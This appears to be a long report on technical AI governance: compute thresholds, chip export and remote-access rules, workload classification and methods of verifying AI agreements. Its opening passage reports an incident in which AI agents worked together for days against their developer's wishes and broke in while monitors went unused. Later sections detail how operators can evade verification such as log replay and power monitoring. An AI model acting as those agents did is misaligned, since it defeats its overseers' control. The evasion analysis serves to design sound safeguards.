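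OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thinks it might be the last one people get. The incident supports the early part of MIRI's account, since agents worked together for days towards something their developer did not want. It is much weaker evidence for the end of that account, because the agents were trying to pass a test and some refused to take part. OpenAI also found afterwards that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make such break-ins more than a hundred times less likely. But it expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If so, guarding one company's weights will hold off this kind of attack only briefly.

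ERA described the incident in its call for fellows for winter 2027, straight after complaining that the field has done fairly little to train researchers in both technical and policy work. The incident doesn't show that more such researchers would have prevented the breach, though a reader could easily conclude this from the order. OpenAI failed to run monitors it already had and to pass on a warning, and it is now fixing both problems itself. ERA could use the incident to make a better argument. It wants its technical AI governance stream to produce governance that does not rely "solely on trust or self-reporting", and outsiders could examine the agents' behaviour only because OpenAI invited them in and supplied the transcripts. OpenAI also set the dates they could cover.

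### Whether a trainee has to choose a danger

One set of skills may help with several of the five dangers. Fellows in one MATS Systems Security stream look for unexpected ways that information enters or leaves the hardware in a data centre, including through the power supplies and the cooling equipment. MATS says that this work helps with international verification, with protecting weights from states, and with containing AI that has escaped control. This is plausible, because if an inspector can learn what a chip is doing from a power reading, a spy could learn something from it too. Careers can also combine these subjects. ERA describes the work of Anjay Friedman, a research manager, as covering the protection of important algorithms, preparation for loss-of-control emergencies, and checks on how data centres are used.

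The claim is convincing for hardware and security skills, but it fails for gradual disempowerment because a power reading can't show that a government has stopped caring about its citizens.

The dangers also call for conflicting policies. Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures by how much of each risk they carry. In one, the US National Project, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. Another, Light-Touch, is roughly the current arrangement, with companies in charge. In a third, Threat of Sabotage, rival states hold each other back by threatening to wreck each other's projects.

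| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship. Somebody who worried only about misuse could happily guard weights for the US National Project, which Barnett and Scher, who both favour a halt, consider reckless. Threat of Sabotage needs security that keeps terrorists out but lets rival states look in, so an engineer who made a data centre secure against states would undermine it.

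The ratings are also awkward for MIRI because the halt gets the same score for lock-in as Light-Touch, yet six months later Scher and colleagues wrote that the default course carries "far greater" risk of authoritarianism. A three-point scale may be too coarse to show the difference, and they may expect Light-Touch to turn into something worse. Still, anyone who mainly fears concentrated power should want a fuller argument before helping to build a system that tracks chips and researchers worldwide.

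The choice matters most for how much cheating a system can miss and still work. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors account for 99% of them. That would be excellent for a rule requiring companies to report large training runs, because officials would still have a good picture of the industry and might catch a company next year that they missed this year. Under a halt, the other 10,000 chips could defeat the agreement, because training a leading model takes thousands. Scher and colleagues likewise say that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

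The problem grows with time because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls, by an estimate they cite, by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous training run takes 10,000 chips today, an equally capable model could be trained in the same time with about 1,100 chips in two years and about 120 in four, unless the research ban slows progress. Their agreement therefore forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

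A fellow who designs a reporting system can assume that most companies will file honestly and concentrate on keeping it cheap, while one who designs a system to enforce a halt has to assume that a state's intelligence service is trying to defeat it. The difference between the two problems may be a little smaller than this suggests. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could enforce a halt without every country joining, and its plan begins with transparency measures that resemble reporting. But a method that works on honest companies won't stop a hostile state just because more governments adopt it. A beginner can learn chip security or auditing before deciding which danger worries her most, but she needs to decide before she designs anything.

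### The objection that this only buys time

Some people think that technical governance merely postpones the problem. If nobody solves alignment, the danger will eventually return when the halt ends, somebody cheats, or better algorithms make the rules unenforceable. MIRI's team largely accepts this. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their own plan and call buying time the first major hurdle.

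They reply that alignment researchers need the time. The main disagreement is about how much time is needed. A short pause might be enough if AI systems can soon do alignment research themselves, as some hope. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

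Critics also ask how the halt would end. In an online discussion of the proposal, *New report*, one commenter responds to the complaint that the treaty has no exit plan by saying that it creates an international body with the power to change the rules. This only provides a way to make an exit plan later. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a record of researchers solving alignment problems over several years, but nobody knows how long that would take.

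MATS answers the objection in its description of the Systems Security track, arguing that even successful alignment research matters in practice only if nobody can steal the weights or tamper with the computers that run them. This is a good answer where the worry is theft or concentrated power, because a model that faithfully does what its operator wants would do the same for a thief, or for a government that wanted to silence its critics.

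The objection holds for loss of control, and it should affect what trainees build. People who expect alignment to be solved within a few years should want rough checks that governments can use now, while those who expect it to take decades need a system that will still work when the hardware for a dangerous training run fits in a single room.

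## Measuring and controlling computing power

Someone who works on compute governance must be able to work out how much computing a model took, how many chips that requires and for how long, and which rules apply as a result. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding what to count is hard because companies with a lot of money at stake will design their chips and contracts around whatever definition officials choose.

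### Estimating a training run

The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (or weights), and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model learns from. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP.

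Take a model with 4×10^11 parameters and 1.5×10^13 training tokens, roughly what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024:

6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP

That is above 10^25, the line in the EU's AI Act, and below 10^26, the line that American rules have tended to use.

To work out how long the run takes, a trainee needs to know the speed of the chips. An H100's advertised speed is just under 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second is a fair assumption. At that rate, 16,000 chips finish the run in about 65 days. They pass the EU's threshold on day 19 and would need about six months to reach 10^26 FLOP. An official who knows only that a company has rented 16,000 H100s for two months can therefore make a good guess about which rules apply.

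Beginners are most likely to make mistakes with N, the number of parameters, because many recent models use only a small part of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate uses the 37 billion and comes to 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6×10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model at six times the threshold.

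DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining, which implies that each chip performed about 3.4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. That speed is plausible for the chips it said it used. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek's figures are true, but an implied speed above the chip's physical limit would have shown that at least one of them was false.

Anyone comfortable with powers of ten can learn this in a day or two. 80,000 Hours considers being able to explain it as important as understanding it, and one of its examples is telling a senator's staffer what a compute threshold means in practice.

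### Which thresholds are law

Two training-compute thresholds from the table below apply today, and the US government has dropped the other two.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the provider must notify the European Commission and evaluate the model | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a report on each new model; the largest developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
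| President Biden's executive order | 10^26 operations | The developer had to report the training run to the US government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 operations | A company would have needed a licence to export a model's unpublished weights | Never enforced; formally removed in November 2026 |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the Biden administration's plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but took another eighteen months to remove it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). During that time, the regulations still contained a control on model weights that nobody applied. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this control has now been removed. Trainees therefore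 need to find out whether a threshold is enforced, as well as what it is.

The two surviving thresholds also measure slightly different quantities. California's statute expressly adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, while the EU refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for training. A developer just under a threshold has an incentive to dispute what belongs in the total, so drafting these definitions requires both machine-learning and legal expertise.

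### How a chip becomes a restricted chip

Export rules measure the speed of a chip rather than the size of a training run. Under the US rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it met both of two tests.

Officials measured computing speed by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. This puts a chip that does many short calculations on the same scale as one that does fewer long ones. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The other test was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the A100's speed.

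Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800. It had the same computing score of 4,992, but its interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes per second, so the rule did not cover it. 80,000 Hours uses this story as its main argument for having technical people in government, and it is a good one. The interconnect test made some sense, since a chip that exchanges data slowly with other chips is less useful in a big cluster. But good engineers can work around losing a third of the speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 whose interconnect Nvidia had also slowed.

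The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the 2022 rule, closed this gap by dropping the interconnect test. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more on what the bureau calls total processing performance (TPP) now needed a licence, however slow its links. The revised rule also restricted some weaker chips with high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that companies could not sell several small chips to do the work of one large one. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) shows that TPP and density still define the most tightly controlled class of chip.

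Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP was about 2,370, half the limit, but its memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters most when a trained model is generating text, so the H20 was much better for running models than you would expect from its TPP. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license to export it.

A chip that scores above the limit may still be sold to China with a licence. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that few orders were coming in. Nvidia told investors the same month that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

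A person drafting such a rule needs to know chip design well enough to guess how the next chip might be designed to get around it. 80,000 Hours' *Expert in AI hardware* says that the expertise in most demand comes only from years of studying or working with hardware, and it lists semiconductor supply chains and manufacturing among the useful subjects. A ten-week fellowship could teach a chip designer a fair amount about export law, but it could hardly teach an export lawyer to design chips. The guide estimated that in mid-2023 only the equivalent of 10 to 20 full-time people concerned with existential risk worked on compute governance, not counting a few more who forecast AI progress.

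### Renting instead of buying

Rules on shipping chips don't stop a customer from renting them where they are. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The Indonesian company bought the chips only after it had found its Chinese customer. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The estimate deserves some caution because nobody publishes a count of rented chips by customer nationality.

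For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had understood that renting out computing power is not an export. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote use as well as for shipments, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. 80,000 Hours describes the House as having voted "to close a loophole", but the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, and by mid-November it had neither. A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. According to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would allow cloud companies to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

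The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted without waiting for Congress. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. (The rule uses "super intelligence" throughout to mean AI, because an executive order has made that the official term.) Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later starts serving such companies also needs a licence. If a data centre refuses to tell a supplier who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

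"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the scores of all the relevant chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's conversion of this to about 750 H100s or H200s, which matches dividing 12 million by a score of 15,800 per chip. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take almost four years to complete the 3.6×10^25 FLOP run. The threshold is therefore far below what a leading developer needs, but far above the 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored. INF Tech's chips, which are newer and faster than H100s, total roughly seven times the threshold.

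WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low", since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice as much without a licence. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. BIS had advised that providing computing power falls outside the export regulations, and it had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A trainee who builds a compliance tool for the rule risks it becoming unnecessary, as did those who built tools for Biden's executive order, though this time the cause might be a court ruling.

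The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS fears that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt if their suppliers file reports. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests addressing the threshold and the method of adding up chips. A fellow who can do the sums above could readily comment on both. MATS lists regulatory comments among the outputs of its Policy and Governance track, and a useful one might show which real data centres a limit of 12 million catches and which a limit of 30 million would miss.

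Congress is also close to acting on other bills. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three of them to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. According to the Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over changes to export rules, the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their chips are, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment. None of the three is law yet, and they do not include the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle the question of authority.

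### Telling one workload from another

The first project in Timothy Fist's 2024 stream at MATS was to sort large cloud jobs into four classes (pretraining, fine-tuning, inference, and anything other than deep learning) without reading the customers' code or data. A cloud company can still see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, how much power the chips draw, and how much traffic passes between them.

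The types of computing job should look different from the outside. Pretraining keeps thousands of chips near full power for weeks, and the chips exchange updates after every step, so network traffic comes in regular bursts. Fine-tuning looks much the same but ends sooner. Inference rises and falls with users' daily activity, and small groups of chips work separately. A climate simulation typically uses 64-bit numbers, which AI training rarely does. A fellow would collect examples of each type, train a classifier on them, and test it on jobs left out of the training data.

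Reportable runs are so rare that even a good classifier may raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company handles 10,000 large jobs a year, 10 of which it should report, and its classifier is right 99% of the time on both reportable and non-reportable jobs. It will catch nearly all of the 10, but it will also flag about 100 jobs that don't need reporting. The company then needs a way to clear the customers behind those jobs without reading their files.

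Accuracy will also decay as new chips, software or algorithms change how a job looks, possibly overnight, and Fist proposed a follow-up project on this problem. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well, so the job looks like inference part of the time and like training the rest. For customers who deliberately disguise their work, he set the realistic goal of making the disguise too expensive to be worthwhile, or at least detectable.

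With the executive order gone, American cloud companies have no federal threshold of 10^26 to check their customers against. But BIS has created another use for the skill. Its November rule exempts data centres that provide computing only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. WilmerHale notes that the exemption excludes any system that generates new content. Fist's four classes don't distinguish training a recommender from training a language model, because both are deep learning, so somebody would have to find signals that do. Legal 500 says BIS has also left questions open about the details of the exemption.

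Fellows have started working on finer distinctions of this sort. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a project by Deeksha Dangwal, a computer architect, on detecting "anti-refusal training", presumably training that makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. The work requires knowledge of machine learning and statistics, and enough experience running cloud systems to know which measurements a company already keeps.

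### What the total leaves out

The oldest objection to compute thresholds is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. MIRI's team uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching the 3.6×10^25 FLOP model would take 1.2×10^25 FLOP after one year and 4×10^24 after two, which is below the EU's threshold. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but many more companies can afford 4×10^24 FLOP than 3.6×10^25, so each cut would increase the number of developers that officials have to monitor.

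Estimates of how long compute will stay a useful measure rest on judgement. *Expert in AI hardware* said that access to cost-effective compute would very likely remain vital for at least five years, and probably longer, although a shortage of data or a sudden improvement in algorithms could change this.

A good deal of computing also happens after pretraining, and an estimate that applies 6ND only to the pretraining data misses it. In reinforcement learning, the model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token and another 6 to train on it. If the example model generates 5×10^12 tokens and trains on all of them, the total is 1.6×10^25 FLOP, which is enough to cross the EU's threshold even without counting pretraining.

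Inference compute is harder to account for. A service that produces 10^12 tokens a day with this model uses as much compute on inference in 45 days as the developer used for pretraining. A user with a hard problem can also pay for the model to think longer or try a thousand times. A model just under a threshold might therefore do better with a large inference budget than a bigger model with a small one. Limits on training compute don't take this into account. The November export rule partly does, because it limits how many chips a customer can access, whatever the customer uses them for.

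The remaining difficulty is that a developer may not need all its chips in one place. According to *Expert in AI hardware*, compute governance is attractive partly because the chips for a leading model have to sit in the same facility to exchange information quickly. If two sites share the example run, each has to send the other an update for 4×10^11 parameters, which is 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending that over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 64 seconds. A training step might take 6 seconds, so sites that exchanged updates after every step would spend over 90% of their time waiting. If they exchange updates only once every hundred steps, waiting takes up about a tenth of their time, but the two copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the training less effective.

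Joshua Obayomi, an undergraduate in computer science and mathematics, spent his ERA fellowship in summer 2026 studying whether reinforcement learning makes it even easier to split training across sites. There is good reason to suspect it does, because much of the work is generating attempts, which each site can do alone. A site needs fresh weights only occasionally, and it sends back text and scores, perhaps a few tens of kilobytes per attempt instead of 800 gigabytes per update. If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training, developers may no longer need the single enormous cluster that inspectors look for.

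Spreading out a training run can also help a customer stay under a limit. Fist described one scheme in which each cloud account holds one worker in a larger run and occasionally swaps updates with the others. He suggested technical limits on how fast data can leave a cluster, which would make the scheme too slow to be worthwhile. In another scheme, one account passes a half-trained model to the next. For this, he suggested that cloud companies report every job above a certain speed, so that officials could use identity checks to help add up the pieces.

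BIS has tried to deal with the problem by adding together "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". That clearly covers one company's sites on a private network. It is less clear whether it covers a Chinese developer that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies, which gives it 7,000 chips while keeping each rental under 12 million TPP. If the sites exchange updates every ten minutes over the public internet, a lawyer could argue either side, and the argument would depend on facts about distributed computing that few lawyers know.

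### Thresholds as a first filter

People who defend thresholds usually concede most of this. They argue that a threshold can be useful without measuring danger, because it only has to pick out, early and with little effort, the few models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests can then show how dangerous those models are. Developers can estimate compute before training starts because they have to book chips and plan their data in advance, whereas capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test. Almost all models are trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so their developers never have to think about the rule.

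Under the AI Act, a provider whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use it, and it can change the threshold without a new law. These powers address the complaint about false alarms fairly well. They address the complaint about efficient small models less well, because the Commission can only designate a model that somebody has brought to its attention.

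Nico Miailhe, who mentored in the same MATS stream as Fist, wanted to rely less on compute thresholds. He hoped that his test of models' reasoning would be a more realistic guide for regulators than those thresholds or existing benchmarks. A good test of that kind would catch a small model that a compute count misses, but it would come later and only if the developer let someone run it. A compute count is crude but still worth keeping, because officials can have it on the first day of training and danger can arise inside a company before a model is released, as at OpenAI in July.

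BIS's threshold for data centres is also a kind of filter, because a supplier above it can still apply for a licence and BIS will consider each case separately. But BIS has not explained what it will consider, so companies do not yet know what would get an application approved.

The defence does not cover an outright ban, because a ban leaves no room for a closer look at the models above the threshold. MIRI's draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, however harmless the model would have been. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are legal, but developers have to report them and accept monitoring, so the threshold still works as a filter in that range. If someone undercounts a run that is just above the upper limit, inspectors will at least be monitoring it and may correct the mistake.

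## Checking claims about AI development

Suppose a government tells a rival that a data centre with 16,000 H100s has spent the past two months answering customers' questions and has trained no models. The rival wants to check, because the same chips could have trained a model with 3.6×10^25 FLOP in that time. It can't ask to see the weights, because anyone who can read them can copy them, and the customers' questions are private. The rival needs a way to verify the claim without exposing the weights or the questions, and without relying on the first government's word.

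*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that would tell them apart, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Physically examining a chip therefore won't show whether it was used for a forbidden training run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides verification into parts. A verifier has to confirm that the declared work happened as described and that it had the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test. The verifier also has to confirm that nobody did undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Most methods address only one of these parts, so a trainee reading a new proposal should first ask which part it addresses.

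### What two fellows wrote in 2024

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, each with a historical precedent and a way to evade it. ERA credits the paper to its 2024 fellows Tom Reed and Jack William Miller, who wrote it with Akash Wasil and with Peter Barnett, now at MIRI. Five of the methods need no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need permission to enter. The last two methods, tracking chips' locations and having chips report forbidden uses, need changes to the hardware.

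The paper is based on reading and informal interviews and doesn't claim to be comprehensive. That makes it a realistic model for a summer project by newcomers. It contains no experiments, but it recommends that researchers take turns trying to defeat the methods and repair them. Much of the work in 2026 does something like this, and several of the people doing it come from fellowships.

These are the main technical methods that a trainee now meets:

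| Method | What the verifier measures | What has to stay secret | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and production monitoring | The number and identity of chips, from factory to data centre | Buyers and sensitive sites | Feasible with known techniques; no international register |
| Site inspection | Chips, cables, seals and records | Anything else in the building | Long record in arms control; untried for an AI treaty |
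| Re-running logged work | Whether a repeat gives the recorded result | Weights, data and code | Research prototypes |
| Power and other physical signals | Electric current or power, from outside the chip | Details of the model that the signal may reveal | Experiments on single chips |
| Bandwidth limits | How fast data moves between groups of chips | The content of the traffic | Proposals |
| Hardware attestation | Signed statements from the chip about its software | Weights, data and the chip's own keys | On sale for ordinary security; needs research for treaties |

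### Counting the chips and visiting them

A register of chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at those factories could record each new chip's identity and follow it through packaging to a registered data centre. The list of MIRI fellowship projects that Brewer and Barnett published includes writing the technical guidance for this.

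A register shows where new chips should be, but not what they are doing, and it misses chips that companies bought before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers would surely do better. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

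Satellites reliably find data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment, when the sites draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. MIRI's draft agreement would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site, a limit about 600 times smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden sites fails first as dangerous training needs fewer chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten also found that most of the proposals concentrate on chips already under supervision, where the problem is easier.

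At a registered site, inspectors can compare the chips with the register and look for signs of tampering. They can visit on a schedule, stay permanently, or arrive at short notice when someone is suspicious. Operators can still hide hardware or falsify records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspections can often stand in for technical methods that do not work yet. This is most convincing for chips that are supposed to be off, because an inspector can see that a rack has no power but can tell very little about what a running rack is computing.

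### Re-running part of the log

A verifier can check a running chip's work by repeating some of it. During training, the operator regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights, and logs the code and data used since the last one. The operator computes a hash of each record and immediately gives it to the verifier. A hash is a short string that changes if the record changes, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it.

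Later the verifier picks some segments of the log at random. The operator loads the checkpoint from the start of each segment into a small cluster that both sides have secured, runs the segment again, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier needs to learn only whether the two match. The verifier has to pick the segments after the operator has handed over the hashes, because otherwise the operator could write honest records for only those segments.

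Suppose 1% of the logged segments are false and the verifier samples 300. Each draw has a 99% chance of landing on a true segment, so the chance of catching at least one false one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The number of draws a verifier needs depends heavily on the share of false segments in the log and hardly at all on the log's length. Three hundred draws work about as well on ten million segments as on ten thousand, which is why sampling is attractive for large training runs. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that a verifier needs 3,200 draws for a 96% chance of detecting a log that is 0.1% false. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, a verifier making 300 draws has a 3% chance of finding it.

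The formula doesn't cover work that the operator left out of the log. If the operator of the 16,000 chips truthfully logs what 12,000 of them did and trains a secret model on the other 4,000, none of the logged segments is false. The chance of catching anything is then 1 − 1^300, or zero, even if the verifier replays the whole log. Over 65 days, those 4,000 chips could do about 9×10^24 FLOP, nine times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

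Replaying a training run may not exactly reproduce even an honest log. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order. Developers can force an exact repeat, but this may slow training or change it. *OVIG* (2026) therefore accepts small differences, up to a limit set by experiment. A wider limit gives a dishonest operator more room to cheat. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. It uses hashes to check that nobody has altered the records, then repeats selected steps and layers inside protected hardware. The opponent in this case is a company that might lose a customer, which is much weaker than a state that wants to hide a weapons programme.

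An operator could also make the declared program inefficient on purpose. Mauricio Baker's stream at MATS has offered a project on detecting code that wastes a lot of computation without affecting the result. The danger is presumably that the operator declares the wasteful version, runs an efficient one, and uses the time saved for something else. A replay would still match, because both versions give the same result.

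### Using power to find what the log leaves out

Every operation takes energy, so an electricity meter that the operator can't touch ought to limit how much work can go missing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how tight the limit is. The meter gives one total:

energy = declared operations × their cost + hidden operations × their cost + overhead

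On an Nvidia A100, a declared 16-bit operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending largely on which numbers the chip is multiplying. The verifier has to accept a reading based on 2.19, because an honest operator might be multiplying numbers that need that much energy. A dishonest operator can choose numbers that need only 1.10, which leaves 1.09 picojoules per declared operation for hidden work. A hidden 8-bit operation uses as little as 0.51, so every declared operation can cover about 2.1 hidden ones. Uncertainty about overhead, such as the power a chip draws when idle, lets the operator hide a further 26% of the chip's capacity.

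The hidden work also needs time on the chip, although 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If h is the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses, then

hidden work ≤ the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The worst case for the verifier is h = 0.42, where both expressions equal 1.16, so the meter can't rule out that the chip did more hidden operations than it could have done at 16 bits with no declared work. This is an upper bound, and an operator may be unable to arrange all the favourable conditions at once. But a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed hid at least 41% of capacity.

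The result improves a lot when the verifier can also re-run the declared work to find out how much energy it should have used. Combined with the paper's other restrictions, this lowers the bound to 5.9%, or the capacity of 944 chips out of 16,000. Re-running and metering are therefore much stronger together than either is alone. A regulator who wants companies to report large training runs could accept a 5.9% bound, but it is too high for a treaty that has to detect dozens of hidden chips. The measurements come from the A100's own energy counter in a laboratory, so the bound might be higher in a real data centre.

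MATS had listed nearly the same question among Baker's projects: how a chip's power use relates to the share of its peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. Tom Kimpson, the paper's lead author and a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, is affiliated with MATS. Trainees need statistics and some physics as well as machine learning for this kind of work.

The shape of a chip's power signal can also show what kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of job. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. Training is recognizable mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights. They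 then disguised training in four ways, each of which made it at least 28% slower. The classifier still detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which mixes small updates into ordinary inference, between 48% and 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule to check for the dip.

A cheaper method, described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), needs no probe. Once a second, it reads nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use, which barely slows the chip. But the operator's software reports the counters and could replay old readings, so the method suits a cloud company watching its customers better than it suits one state watching another.

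Both classifiers have to learn what training looks like, including disguised training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the supply current of a chip doing only permitted work and built a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, which makes the false-alarm figure less impressive than it sounds. The model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters.

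Kimpson's findings from spoiling the reference recordings are more useful to a trainee. When the recordings left out some permitted work altogether, the monitor raised alarms constantly, so the fault was obvious. Contaminating the recordings with training was worse because the fault was harder to notice. Kimpson had used 340 five-second samples of permitted work to set the alarm level. When he added 18 samples of training, 90 seconds in total, the monitor missed the best-hidden training completely and raised no alarms. It still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, so testing it with that wouldn't have exposed the fault. A verifier who adopts this method has to watch the operator make the recordings and keep testing the monitor with training that is hard to spot.

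Nobody has yet published an experiment of this kind on a full data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whole sites, but with simulated power traces.

Physical signals are also a risk to honest operators. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used them to recover a model's design and even its weights. A good instrument would therefore show the verifier what class of job is running but keep the raw signal private.

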